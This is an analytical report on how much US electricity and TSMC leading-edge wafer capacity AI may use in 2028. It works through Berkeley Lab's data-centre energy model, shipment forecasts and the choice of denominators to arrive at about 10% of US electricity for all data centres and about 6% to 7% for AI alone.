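# AI compute demand in 2028 as a share of US electricity and of TSMC's leading-edge wafer capacity

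## What the two shares measure

Artificial intelligence (AI) needs electricity and chips made in the most advanced factories. The electricity goes mainly to data centres, buildings full of networked computers, many of them in the United States. Most of the chips come from Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes processors to other companies' designs and has roughly 90% of the world's advanced capacity. Analysts have tried to estimate the shares of US electricity and of TSMC's leading-edge output that AI will use by 2028.

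Estimates of the two shares are far apart. In 2024 Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, estimated that all data centres would use 6.7% to 12% of US electricity in 2028. Its update, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), puts the 2028 figure at 464 terawatt-hours, near the middle of that range. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, expected AI to take 86% of one TSMC process family, N3, in 2027. Yet *Methodology*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates that four large chip designers used only about 10% of a broader group of processes in 2025. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated both shares in *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, from Situational Awareness. He expected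 AI to use 20% of US electricity production and about 100% of leading-edge wafers around 2028.

Estimates of these shares vary partly because AI is growing fast. Much of the remaining variation comes from what each analyst counts in the numerator and denominator.

### From wafer to data centre

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models. Nvidia's H100 is an older accelerator but a simple example, because it has a single logic die, the piece of silicon that does the computing. The die is cut from a wafer, a 300 mm silicon disc on which TSMC prints the same circuit many times. TSMC groups its manufacturing processes into families named, from older to newer, N5, N3, N2 and A16. The H100 belongs to the N5 family, as do the later Blackwell chips that Nvidia markets as "4 nm". Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, uses N3.

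After testing, TSMC cuts the wafer into dies and discards the faulty ones. The fraction that works is the yield, which Epoch AI puts at 50% to 85% for advanced processes, with larger dies doing worse. The good dies then go through CoWoS, a packaging process that joins them to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron. When a package fails, the die inside it is lost too. Epoch AI therefore converts accelerators into wafers like this:

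logic wafers = accelerators ÷ (accelerators' worth of dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

With illustrative values of 60 dies per wafer, a 70% die yield and a 95% packaging yield, one wafer gives about 40 accelerators, so a million accelerators need about 25,000 wafers. Aschenbrenner's rough figure for the H100 was 35 per wafer. Analysts also quote CoWoS capacity in 300 mm wafers per month, but those are packaging wafers, while the share in this report counts logic wafers. The difference is large, as Epoch AI estimated that the same four designers took over 90% of CoWoS capacity in 2025.

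The finished accelerator goes into a server with other accelerators, ordinary processors (CPUs) that manage them, and network chips. Most H100s are in servers of eight. Nvidia's newer NVL72 rack holds 72 accelerators, four in each of its 18 servers. The servers go into a data centre, which also contains storage, network switches, power equipment and cooling.

Analysts count wafers near the start of this path. Epoch AI bases its total on TSMC's revenue, which TSMC books on shipment, so it counts a wafer when TSMC ships it finished, about ten weeks before the accelerator is sold. Others count wafer starts, when the blank disc enters the factory.

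The electricity count also depends on exactly where it is measured. An H100 alone draws up to 700 watts. Including its share of cooling, networking and storage raises that to about 1,400 watts, according to a SemiAnalysis estimate that Aschenbrenner cites. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a facility's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. Smith and colleagues model an average PUE of 1.145 for US facilities serving AI in 2024, so cooling and power losses add 14.5% to what the equipment uses. Most of the gap between 700 and 1,400 watts must therefore come from the other computing equipment.

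### Gigawatts and terawatt-hours

Gigawatts (GW) measure power, the rate at which a data centre draws electricity, and terawatt-hours (TWh) measure energy, the total it uses over a period. A year has 8,760 hours, so a constant draw of 1 GW uses 8.76 TWh a year. Dividing Berkeley Lab's 464 TWh by 8.76 gives an average draw of about 53 GW.

Announcements of new data centres rarely give that average. According to the *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, 2025), the laboratory reports electricity consumed, whereas the industry tends to quote nameplate capacity, the computing load a facility can serve. Utilities use interconnection capacity, the maximum power a data centre asks the grid to be able to supply, which also covers cooling and a safety margin. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centres use around 50% of their interconnection capacity on average, but warn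 that the evidence for this is thin. On that assumption, 464 TWh corresponds to about 106 GW of connections. Multiplying 106 GW by 8.76 would give about 928 TWh, twice the energy used.

Shares of capacity and shares of energy also differ because demand on the rest of the grid peaks well above its average. In an invented example, a country has an average load of 500 GW and a peak of 800 GW. Its data centres average 50 GW, draw 60 GW in the grid's peak hour and have connections for 100 GW. They use 10% of the country's energy but account for 7.5% of its peak demand, and their connections equal 12.5% of that peak. The peak matters to a utility deciding how many power stations to build. Dividing the connections by the average load gives 20%, which isn't a useful figure because it compares a capacity with an average.

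Energy use can also change while capacity stays the same. In one of the Berkeley scenarios for 2030, servers answering users' requests run at higher load and draw more power when idle, which raises electricity use by more than 20% with the same equipment and connections.

### The electricity share

Measured in annual energy, the electricity share is:

electricity share = electricity used for AI in the US in 2028 ÷ all electricity used in the US in 2028

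Most published figures for electricity use count all data centres, including those that store photographs or process bank payments. Smith and colleagues exclude only cryptocurrency mining. In their central case, AI servers use 55% of data centre electricity in 2030, so attributing all of it to AI overstates AI's share considerably. The 55% covers only the servers, with their cooling and external network equipment counted in other categories. Anyone reporting an AI-only share has to state whether it includes those.

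On-site generation complicates both the numerator and the denominator, because some data centres may build their own power plants and do without a grid connection. An estimate that starts from the number of machines, like Berkeley Lab's, includes their consumption, but a forecast of grid load may miss it. If a country uses 5,000 TWh, and its data centres use 500 TWh of that and generate 100 TWh of it themselves, their share of all electricity is 10%, but their share of grid electricity is 400 ÷ 4,900, or 8.2%. Smith and colleagues take their denominator from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees grid reliability, and note that one of their comparisons assumes the corporation's forecast treats data centres consistently with theirs.

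Aschenbrenner calculated his 20% differently, dividing AI's worldwide power needs by US electricity production. He said in a footnote that not all of that demand would be in the United States. His figure conveys scale, but AI's share of US electricity on his assumptions would be lower, in proportion to the computing done abroad.

### The wafer share

The corresponding fraction for chips is:

wafer share = leading-edge wafers TSMC makes for AI in 2028 ÷ all leading-edge wafers TSMC makes in 2028

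The narrowest numerator covers accelerators only. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, the dataset behind its estimates, tracks accelerators from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. It omits host CPUs and network chips, as well as accelerators from smaller designers such as Meta and Microsoft. Chiam and colleagues include host CPUs and networking. Including host CPUs matters more with each generation, because the Vera CPU in Nvidia's Rubin racks is made entirely of N3 silicon and competes with the accelerators for wafers. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman, said on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, are raising demand for CPUs in AI data centres on top of accelerators.

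"Leading edge" has no fixed meaning either. TSMC's "advanced technology" category includes processes as old as 7 nm, which predates N5. *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026), a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, gives the revenue split for the third quarter of 2026, which shows how much the definition matters. The sums in the middle rows are derived.

| Processes in the denominator | Share of TSMC's wafer revenue, Q3 2026 | AI's share if it bought all N3 wafers and no others |
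|---|---|---|
| N3 alone | 33% | 100% |
| N3 and N2 | 41% | 80% |
| N3, N2 and N5 | 69% | 48% |
| All of these plus 7 nm | 79% | 42% |

The last column is hypothetical and measures shares of revenue. Newer wafers cost more, so shares by wafer count would differ somewhat. The column still shows that the same AI orders can produce a share of 100% or 42%, depending on which nodes count as leading-edge. In practice the numerator also changes, because Blackwell accelerators count only if N5 is included.

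For 2028, the natural definition of leading-edge capacity is N3, N2 and A16, and a wider definition would add N5. The boundaries will keep changing because TSMC is converting N5 tools to make N3 wafers, which moves capacity into the newer group. It also plans to start volume production of A14, the family after N2 and A16, in 2028.

The wafer share also depends on the year chosen for the denominator. Aschenbrenner compared AI's needs in 2028 with TSMC's production in 2024, which he put at about 400,000 wafers a month, including 7 nm. His "~100%" means that AI would need about that many wafers in 2028. If TSMC's output has grown by then, the same number of wafers will be a smaller share of it.

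### A stock and a flow

The electricity share covers every AI machine running in the United States during 2028, whatever year it arrived, whereas the wafer share covers one year of TSMC's production for customers worldwide. Smith and colleagues assume that an AI server with accelerators lasts five years on average. In their central case, suppliers ship 4.4 million such servers to US data centres in 2030, when nearly 19 million AI servers are running. That year's shipments are therefore less than a quarter of the servers in use.

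The two shares can therefore move separately. If accelerator shipments go 1, 2, 4, 8 from 2024 to 2027 and then stay at 8 in 2028, and TSMC's total output is also flat, AI's wafer share does not change between 2027 and 2028. The installed base still grows by 48%, from 15.5 to 23, because 8 units are added and only the 0.5 from 2023 retires. Electricity use grows with it if each machine draws the same power. Conversely, cutting the assumed machine lifetime from five years to four lowers Berkeley Lab's 2030 electricity figure by 9% without changing shipments or the wafers they need.

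The two shares also differ because of where chips are installed. An accelerator shipped to the Netherlands uses TSMC wafer capacity but no US electricity. Smith and colleagues lacked data on where custom accelerators such as Google's end up, so they assigned the entire world supply of them to the United States, although Google rents out its chips in Taiwan, the Netherlands and other places. Unsold chips also use wafer capacity but no electricity. Epoch AI, citing Reuters, counts about 700,000 of Nvidia's H200 accelerators in inventory at the end of 2025.

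Aschenbrenner, crediting the researcher Carl Shulman, observed that smartphones took close to half of leading-edge production in 2024 but sit idle most of the time and use little energy for their area of silicon. When TSMC shifts wafers from a phone maker to an accelerator designer, total wafer output stays the same but electricity use rises. Once AI holds nearly all the wafers, its wafer share can barely rise, but its electricity use can keep growing as TSMC opens new factories.

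### Demand and deployment

Strictly, demand is the amount buyers would take at a given price if suppliers could deliver it. Most published figures for AI "demand" are forecasts of deployment, meaning what manufacturers will ship and data centre owners will switch on. Deployment is lower than demand during a shortage, and there is good evidence of one. Chiam and colleagues reported in March 2026 that the largest cloud companies would spend more if they could get the silicon.

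Berkeley Lab's electricity forecast reflects a limited supply of chips. Its figures for accelerator shipments come from the market research firm IDC. IDC's analysts told the laboratory that the supply of dies currently limits the market, and they forecast future high-end accelerators largely from expected die production. The electricity figure therefore depends on an assumption about how many wafers TSMC will make for AI, and it is a poor guide to how much electricity buyers would use if chips were plentiful. Smith and colleagues also do not model a sharp change in the availability of grid power.

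TSMC assesses demand itself before it builds factories. According to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*, a Korean news report on the company's October 2026 earnings call, TSMC checks customers' plans against their finances, data centre construction and power supply, and has sent teams to the United States to look at the construction and power supply. It concluded that demand still exceeded supply and that 2027 would be tighter than 2026. TSMC had an interest in reassuring investors, as chip shares were falling that day. But it would also bear much of the cost of building too many factories, which makes its statement more credible than a sales forecast. The statement is evidence of unmet demand but doesn't show how large it is, and TSMC's Wei said he could not tell whether the gap would widen or narrow.

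A forecast of unconstrained demand can exceed what manufacturers can produce, but a share of actual output cannot exceed 100%. Aschenbrenner's figure for about 2030, for example, is four times TSMC's 2024 capacity. Power can also limit AI compute after the chips are made. Accelerators waiting for a grid connection count towards the wafer share in the year TSMC made their wafers, but add almost nothing to the electricity share until they can be turned on.

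## Estimating data centre electricity from chip shipments

In Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's June 2026 report, Smith and colleagues estimate data centre electricity use with a bottom-up model. They start from the servers, storage drives and network switches shipped to US data centres, work out how many are still running in a given year, and multiply by the power each one draws. Many other forecasts extrapolate from utilities' expectations of load. Utilities have historically expected more demand than arrived, as Smith and her co-authors noted in the laboratory's previous report, published in December 2024.

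As a single formula, the model is:

annual electricity = sum over equipment types of (units in service × average power per unit × 8,760 hours × PUE)

The units in service are those that suppliers shipped within the equipment's lifetime. Because the model counts servers, Smith and colleagues first divide the number of accelerators by the number in each server. For example, four million accelerators at four per server fill a million servers. If each server averages 2 kilowatts (kW), together they draw 2 GW and use 17.5 TWh a year. With a PUE of 1.14, the data centres that hold them use 20 TWh.

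### Counting accelerators

The most important input is the number of accelerators. Using IDC's data, Smith and colleagues count just over 7 million shipped in 2024 and expect 19 million in 2030. Of those shipped in 2024, 73% were graphics processors (GPUs), mostly Nvidia's H100 and H200. The other 27% were custom accelerators, which companies design for their own data centres. Google and Meta had nearly equal shares of these, and Amazon had a smaller one. IDC expects the custom share to rise until 2026, then return to its 2024 level by 2030.

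IDC estimates these numbers from server makers' reports of current and planned production, chip factories' supply and capital spending, memory makers' output of HBM, and industry interviews. It also forecasts accelerator revenue and converts it to units using average selling prices and an assumed mix of products. Omdia, another market research firm, makes separate worldwide estimates, which Smith and colleagues compare with IDC's and use to allocate accelerators to types of server. Custom accelerators are the hardest to count because their manufacturers usually report custom chip revenue as a single total and their owners rarely disclose how many they run.

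IDC's latest shipment forecasts for 2030 are up to 50% lower than the ones the laboratory used in 2024, yet its revenue forecast rose substantially between mid-2025 and December 2025. The conversion from revenue to units helps explain this. If an analyst expects sales of $300 billion at $30,000 per accelerator, she forecasts 10 million units. If she later expects $400 billion at $60,000 each, her unit forecast falls to 6.7 million, although her revenue forecast has risen by a third. Smith and colleagues see a shift of this kind, towards fewer, more expensive and more powerful accelerators. Part of the cut also comes from a change in IDC's counting method, which now converts future high-end GPUs into equivalents of one Nvidia model, the B300. For both reasons, halving the unit forecast doesn't halve the estimated electricity use.

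Chip orders give analysts a firm basis for forecasts only six months to two years ahead. The laboratory's shipment data end in late 2025, so even 2028 is beyond that range. Smith was more optimistic in a January 2025 conference talk, saying that forecasts three or four years out can draw on chip orders and buildings under construction. She called longer forecasts, which would include those for 2030, much more speculative.

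IDC's newer forecast, *Semiconductor Market to Surge Past the Trillion-Dollar Threshold* (April 2026), puts data centre chip sales at $477.1 billion in 2026 and $843.2 billion in 2030. These figures are a poor guide to electricity use because they include memory. IDC expects sales of DRAM, the main type of working memory, to nearly triple in 2026, largely because data centre owners are buying more expensive kinds and paying a premium to secure them. IDC also identifies HBM as the main constraint on accelerator supply, whereas its analysts had told the laboratory that the constraint was dies. If HBM is the tighter limit, a forecast based on die production could be too high.

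### Where the custom accelerators are

Smith and colleagues place every custom accelerator in the United States because IDC uses its worldwide totals as its US forecast. In their scenarios, raising custom shipments by 15% adds 15 TWh in 2030. If electricity use rises in proportion to shipments, this implies that custom accelerators and their cooling use about 100 TWh that year. If a quarter of these accelerators ran outside the United States, US data centres would use about 25 TWh (4%) less.

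The number of custom accelerators is more uncertain than their location. A market study covered in insideHPC's *Study* (2025) forecasts that they will make up half of all accelerator shipments by 2029, while IDC forecasts about 27% in 2030. The gap is probably wider than it looks, because IDC's figure includes custom accelerators worldwide but only GPUs shipped to the United States. The effect on electricity use depends on whether the extra custom accelerators replace GPUs or add to them. If GPU shipments stayed at IDC's level of roughly 14 million in 2030, custom accelerators would have to reach the same number to make up half, which is nearly three times IDC's forecast. The 15% increase that the laboratory tests would then be far too small. The laboratory chose 15% to get closer to Omdia's forecast, which is much higher than IDC's but may include custom chips unrelated to AI.

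### From shipments to running servers

Smith and colleagues group accelerators into servers because a server's rated power also covers its CPUs, memory and other components. They count each of the 18 servers in an NVL72 rack separately. For 2024, they assign 55% of the most advanced GPUs to four-GPU servers and the rest to eight-GPU servers, with the four-GPU share rising to 100% by 2030. They assign other GPUs to servers that hold two, four or eight. They use an average of six custom accelerators per server before 2026 and five from 2026 onward.

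These allocations give just over 1.5 million accelerated servers in 2024, compared with an expected 4.4 million in 2030. Server shipments grow slightly faster than accelerator shipments because servers with four accelerators displace servers with eight. The laboratory also adds AI servers that have no accelerators, only two CPUs with more memory and faster networking than usual. It estimates their number from the number of accelerated servers, using a ratio from Omdia.

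To estimate how many accelerated servers are running, Smith and colleagues take the previous year's number, add new shipments and subtract those shipped five years earlier. As a rough check, if shipments grew at a steady rate from 1.5 million in 2024 to 4.4 million in 2030, shipments from 2026 to 2030 would total about 16 million. The laboratory's total for all AI servers in 2030 is nearly 19 million, and CPU-only servers could account for the difference. Suppliers also ship 19 million accelerators that year, but the match is a coincidence. In 2024, only 4.2 million accelerated servers were running.

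The five-year lifetime matches what IDC and Omdia report for servers now in use, but the other evidence is anecdotal. Smith and colleagues cite one press report in which an unnamed Google architect expected data centre GPUs to last one to three years, and another in which Google said its eight-year-old custom accelerators were still fully used. Shortening the lifetime by a fifth, to four years, lowers their 2030 estimate by only 59 TWh, or 9%, because conventional servers are unaffected and the AI servers that drop out are from the oldest year, when shipments were smaller.

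This scenario holds shipments constant on the grounds that buyers already take lifetimes into account when they order. That is reasonable if the uncertainty is only about how long today's machines last on average. If machines were failing sooner than their owners expected, the owners would probably buy replacements, and electricity use would fall by less than 59 TWh.

### Power, storage and cooling

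For each type of server, the laboratory averages the rated power of the models shipped in a year. In an example from the 2024 report by Smith and her co-authors, the GPUs shipped are divided equally among four classes of server, rated at 3.4, 6.5, 10.2 and 12.2 kW, so the average rating is about 8 kW. In the 2026 update, ratings for servers with Nvidia GPUs come from Nvidia's specification sheets, and ratings for servers with AMD, Amazon or Google chips come from Omdia. The update does not list the power of Meta's custom accelerators, although Meta shipped about as many as Google in 2024, so the average for custom servers could be too high or too low.

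Servers rarely draw their rated power, so Smith and colleagues estimate average power from working and idle power, weighted by server utilisation. For a server with four GPUs, this average peaks at just over 2 kW. This is consistent with their 2030 totals of about 357 TWh for 19 million AI servers, which is an average draw of 41 GW, or about 2.1 kW per server.

The estimates for storage and networking come from the 2024 report. For storage, Smith and her co-authors convert the terabytes shipped into a number of drives and multiply by the watts each drive uses. They expect nearly 340 million drives by the end of 2028, using 22 TWh that year. For networking, they count Ethernet ports by speed and add InfiniBand switches, which connect servers in AI clusters, at 700 watts each. They expect networking to use 23 TWh in 2028, with InfiniBand accounting for 45%. They count the links between accelerators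 inside an AI system as part of the server. Network equipment is using more power as AI clusters grow, so the laboratory checked in 2026 whether these assumptions were out of date. It kept them because Omdia divided power among servers, storage and networking in very similar proportions.

The laboratory uses PUE to account for cooling and power losses. It simulates nine cooling systems in different kinds of data centre, using data from 965 US weather stations. The simulations assume that cooling systems run as designed. Smith and her co-authors say this is rarely true, and partly allow for it by using data from older, less efficient facilities. For facilities serving AI, PUE falls from 1.145 in 2024 to 1.136 in 2030. The average for all US data centres falls from 1.45 to 1.36 over the same period, as a larger share of servers is in large buildings with efficient cooling.

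### Results for 2024 to 2030

Smith and colleagues estimate that US data centres used 192 TWh in 2024. Berkeley Lab (2025) puts the 2014 figure at 58 TWh. In Smith and colleagues' Reference Case, which uses their data without adjustment, consumption grows by 22% in 2025 and 29% in 2026, which works out at about 302 TWh, then reaches 464 TWh in 2028 and 649 TWh in 2030. The scenarios start in 2025, but Smith and colleagues tabulate their results only for 2030.

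| Scenario | What changes | Electricity in 2030 (TWh) | Difference from Reference Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference Case | Nothing | 649 | – |
| Fewer shipments | 15% fewer GPUs and custom accelerators | 578 | −10.8% |
| More custom chips | 15% more custom accelerators | 664 | +2.4% |
| Shorter lifetime | Accelerated servers last four years | 590 | −9.1% |
| All low | Every uncertain input at its lowest value | 521 | −19.6% |
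| All high | Every uncertain input at its highest value | 843 | +29.9% |

The scenario with fewer shipments allows for further cuts to forecasters' unit counts and for some of the accelerators being abroad. The combined range extends further above the central estimate than below it, mainly because it includes the scenario with busier servers and higher idle power. Smith and colleagues think it unlikely that every input would reach its extreme in the same direction, and they present the combined range as a stress test.

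Applying the same percentages to 464 TWh would give a range of about 373 to 603 TWh for 2028. This range is rather crude because errors in shipment forecasts have less time to build up by 2028 than by 2030.

The combined range covers only the inputs that the laboratory varied. In early 2025 the International Energy Agency, using much the same method, projected about 430 TWh for US data centres in 2030, which is outside that range and a third below the Reference Case. Smith and colleagues attribute the difference to assumptions about shipments. A 15% change in shipments is small compared with that gap and with the halving of IDC's own unit forecasts. Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026* still rates the laboratory's 2024 model as the best technical baseline for US demand, but notes that it is sensitive to GPU shipments and to assumptions about how owners run their machines.

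### Changes since the 2024 report

In December 2024 the laboratory gave only a range for 2028, of about 325 to 580 TWh. The component figures published with it roughly reproduce both ends. In the low case, servers use about 240 TWh. Adding 45 TWh for storage and networking and multiplying the sum by a PUE of 1.15 gives 328 TWh. In the high case, servers use about 380 TWh, and adding the same 45 TWh and multiplying by a PUE of 1.35 gives 574 TWh.

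The range reflects uncertainty about how many GPUs suppliers would ship and how data centres would run them. IDC sharply raised its shipment forecast between 2023 and 2024, so the older forecast serves as the lower bound and the newer one as the upper bound. The range also allows for different values of the share of time that AI servers work, the power they draw when working, and PUE. The 2026 update holds working power and PUE fixed, on the grounds that the measurements and simulations behind them are reliable. Its range therefore looks narrower partly because fewer inputs vary.

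Smith and colleagues raised the estimate by including custom accelerators, which the 2024 report had left out, and by adding newer, more powerful servers. They lowered it by using IDC's smaller GPU counts, cutting the lifetime of accelerated servers from 5.7 years to five, and halving the assumed utilisation of servers that answer users' requests. They also stopped holding the total number of servers fixed. The 2024 report had counted each GPU server that suppliers didn't ship as a conventional server, which offset some of the electricity saved.

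The new figure of 464 TWh is close to the middle of the old range, but this only weakly supports the old inputs, because large changes in both directions happened to roughly cancel out. The 192 TWh for 2024, the first year that can be checked, is at the bottom of the range the laboratory had projected. The laboratory's estimate for 2023 has also fallen, from 176 TWh to about 168 TWh, judging by the growth rate that Smith and colleagues give.

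In 2016 the laboratory expected data centre electricity use to stay flat until 2020. Its later estimates for 2018 to 2020 are above every scenario it published in 2016, because none of those scenarios included the growth of AI. However, the 2016 report overestimated the power of the largest servers. It assumed that their power would keep rising by 7% a year, reaching 20 kW by 2020. Smith and her co-authors now use 10 kW, in line with the most powerful such machines on the market.

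### What the model leaves out

Smith and colleagues extend current trends. They don't model technical breakthroughs, sudden market changes, new regulation, disruptions to chip supply or shortages of grid power, because they say quantifying these would require speculation beyond their data. They also exclude cryptocurrency mining, which the 2024 report estimated separately.

Grid shortages matter most for 2028 because the model counts every server as running as soon as it ships. If half of them waited a year for a grid connection, the forecast would be too high even if IDC's shipment figures were exactly right. A disruption at TSMC or the memory makers would also lower electricity use, but gradually, because servers from earlier years would keep running. A breakthrough in efficiency could raise or lower the total, depending on how much more computing buyers wanted once it became cheaper.

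### AI's part of the total

None of these totals is for AI alone, but Smith and colleagues publish enough detail to derive the following breakdown for 2030. AI servers use 55% of the 649 TWh total, or 357 TWh. This is 84% of the electricity used by all servers, so conventional servers use about 68 TWh. Dividing 649 TWh by the average PUE of 1.36 gives 477 TWh for all computing equipment, which leaves 52 TWh for storage and networking. Networking's share of the total stays roughly constant at about 4.5%, or 29 TWh. The remaining 23 TWh for storage is close to the laboratory's 2028 projection of 22 TWh, so the breakdown appears sound.

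There is no such breakdown for 2028, but most of the parts other than AI servers change slowly enough to interpolate.

| Step for 2028 | TWh | Source or assumption |
|---|---|---|
| All data centres | 464 | Published |
| All computing equipment | 334 | Total divided by a PUE of 1.39, interpolated between 2024 and 2030 |
| Conventional servers | 66 | Interpolated between nearly 60 in 2023 and 68 in 2030 |
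| Storage | 22 | Published in the 2024 report |
| Networking | 21 | 4.5% of the total |
| AI servers | 225 | What remains of the 334 |
| Networking for AI | 9 to 16 | 45% to 77% of networking |
| AI servers and networking | 234 to 241 | Sum |

The main assumption is that conventional servers grow slowly and steadily. The lower figure for AI networking includes only InfiniBand's 45% share, while the higher figure assumes that AI's share of networking is the same as its share of server electricity. Applying the 55% for 2030 to the 2028 total would give 255 TWh for AI servers instead of 225, which is probably too high because AI's share is still rising between 2028 and 2030.

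Cooling makes a larger difference. With the laboratory's PUE of about 1.14 for AI facilities, AI would use 267 to 275 TWh in 2028, but the laboratory's published totals seem to include more cooling for AI than that. The scenario with 15% fewer accelerators changes only the electricity for AI servers and their cooling. Server electricity falls by 54 TWh (15% of 357 TWh), while the total falls by 71 TWh. Each unit saved in the servers therefore saves about 1.3 units overall, which is close to the national average PUE of 1.36 and well above 1.14. If AI servers have average overheads in 2028 too, AI would use 326 to 335 TWh of the 464 TWh.

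The AI-only estimate for 2028 is therefore about 270 to 330 TWh. The upper figure is consistent with the published total. The lower figure applies if AI facilities are as efficient as in the simulations, but then the national total should also be about 60 TWh lower. Actual cooling systems tend to be less efficient than simulated ones, so a figure inside the range is more likely than one at the bottom. The range excludes AI's portion of the 22 TWh for storage. It also depends on the Reference Case, so an error in the shipment forecast would move both ends.

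Energy Central, summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports researchers' projection that AI alone could use up to 326 TWh in 2028. Its agreement with the upper figure may be a coincidence. Servers use about 380 TWh in the high case of the laboratory's 2024 report, and subtracting 60 TWh for conventional servers leaves 320 TWh. The 326 TWh may therefore be that report's upper limit for AI servers alone, before cooling. If so, it should be compared with 225 TWh.

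## Data centres and AI as a share of US electricity in 2028

If Berkeley Lab's forecast of 464 TWh is right, data centres will use about 10% of US electricity in 2028, and AI will use about 6% to 7%. Both percentages are calculated using an estimate of total US electricity use that year, because Smith and colleagues publish shares for 2024 (4.7%) and 2030 (11.8%) but not for 2028.

### The denominator

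The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US government's energy statistics agency, publishes a monthly forecast that currently ends in 2027. In November 2026, EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) put generation by the electric power sector at almost 4,390 TWh in 2026 and forecast growth of 1.2% in 2027, which gives 4,443 TWh. Another year of growth at that rate would bring generation to 4,496 TWh in 2028, and 464 TWh is 10.3% of that. The share would change little, to 10.2%, if generation instead grew by 2.7% in 2028, as EIA expects for 2026.

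Total US electricity consumption is the closest match for the 464 TWh, which is what data centres consume. Power-sector generation leaves out electricity that factories and other businesses generate for themselves, and it includes electricity lost on the way to customers. EIA's total for all generators adds the self-generated electricity but still includes the losses. The Arizona Daily Star reported that EIA's September forecast was for consumption of 4,270 TWh in 2026 and 4,349 TWh in 2027.

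Smith and colleagues instead used a forecast from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). Their figure of 649 TWh for data centres in 2030 is 11.8% of the national total, which implies a total of 5,500 TWh. They calculate that use outside data centres grows by 926 TWh between 2024 and 2030 on NERC's forecast, while data centres add 457 TWh. Subtracting both increases gives a total of 4,117 TWh for 2024, and linear interpolation gives about 5,040 TWh for 2028.

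The table shows the electricity use of all data centres, and the AI-only estimate of 270 to 330 TWh, as shares of each US electricity total. All the 2028 figures are derived. The EIA rows extend each series by one year at its 2027 growth rate.

| Denominator | 2027 (TWh) | 2028 (TWh) | All data centres | AI only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-sector generation, EIA | 4,443 | 4,496 | 10.3% | 6.0–7.3% |
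| Generation by all sectors, EIA | 4,595 | 4,652 | 10.0% | 5.8–7.1% |
| Consumption, EIA | 4,349 | 4,430 | 10.5% | 6.1–7.4% |
| Total load, NERC | 4,809 | 5,040 | 9.2% | 5.4–6.5% |

The NERC figure is probably too high. Consumption would have to grow by about 8% a year to rise from the 4,349 TWh EIA expects in 2027 to 5,500 TWh in 2030. US demand grew by about 1.7% a year between 2020 and 2025, and by 0.1% a year between 2005 and 2019, according to EIA's *Fossil generation could rise with faster-than-expected growth in data center power demand* (2026).

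NERC may also be counting far more data centres than Berkeley Lab does. Smith and colleagues attribute only a third of NERC's forecast growth to 2030 to data centres, with all other electricity use growing by 24% in six years. But NERC attributes most of its forecast growth in peak demand to new data centres, according to the trade publication Utility Dive. It expects the summer peak to rise by 224 GW over ten years. The 1,383 TWh increase in annual use by 2030 averages 158 GW, which is large compared with that rise in the peak. Average demand rises that much only if most of the new load runs day and night, as data centres do.

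If NERC's total includes more data-centre demand than Berkeley Lab's estimate, dividing that estimate by NERC's total understates the share. Grid Strategies, a consultancy that reviewed NERC's assessment, argues that data centres may need much less power than NERC assumes.

Building the denominator from Berkeley Lab's figures avoids the mismatch. US consumption was 4,195 TWh in 2025, and data centres used about 234 TWh of it on Berkeley Lab's path, so everything else used 3,961 TWh. If everything else stays flat, the 2028 total is 4,425 TWh and the data centre share is 10.5%. If it grows by 1% a year, the share is 10.2%, and at 2% a year it is 9.9%. The share is therefore about 10% under any plausible assumption about the rest of the economy. The same method gives about 14% for 2030 if everything else stays flat, compared with the published 11.8%.

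Uncertainty about data centres' own electricity use affects the share more. Applying Berkeley Lab's 2030 error range to 2028 gives 373 to 603 TWh. If all other use is 3,966 TWh (EIA's consumption forecast of 4,430 TWh minus 464 TWh for data centres), that would be 8.6% to 13.2% of US electricity.

### Comparing the forecast with EIA's outlook for 2027

We can also check the 464 TWh against EIA's forecast. Berkeley Lab's growth rates put data-centre electricity use at about 234 TWh in 2025 and 302 TWh in 2026. Steady growth from there to 464 TWh in 2028 would be 24% a year, so use would rise by 72 TWh in 2027, to about 374 TWh. But EIA expects power-sector generation for the entire country to rise by only 53 TWh that year.

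EIA includes data centres in the commercial sector, so that sector gives a more direct comparison. Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026) gives EIA's October growth rates for commercial consumption as 2.9% in 2025, 3.7% in 2026 and 2.8% in 2027. The last row of the table applies those rates to commercial sales of 1,493 TWh in 2025.

| Increase on the previous year (TWh, derived) | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
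|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres, Berkeley Lab | 42 | 68 | 72 |
| Generation by all sectors, EIA | 116 | 114 | 56 |
| Commercial sector, EIA | 42 | 55 | 43 |

Weather explains part of the mismatch in 2027. The summer of 2026 was hot and EIA assumes a milder one in 2027, so it expects households to use less. Combining growth in 2026 and 2027 removes some of that effect. Between 2025 and 2027, generation rises by 170 TWh and data centres add 140 TWh of demand, which leaves 30 TWh for all other growth and for transmission losses. That isn't impossible, given how flat US demand was before 2020, but it is tight, because EIA expects industrial use alone to grow by 1.2% and then 2.7%, or about 42 TWh over the two years.

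The commercial figures are harder to reconcile with Berkeley Lab's path, because they rise by 98 TWh over the two years, 42 TWh less than data centres add on that path. If all data centres buy their electricity as commercial customers, offices, shops and other commercial buildings would have to cut their use by about 3% for both forecasts to hold. Efficiency improvements could cut use by that much, but use in the rest of the sector seems to have been flat in 2025.

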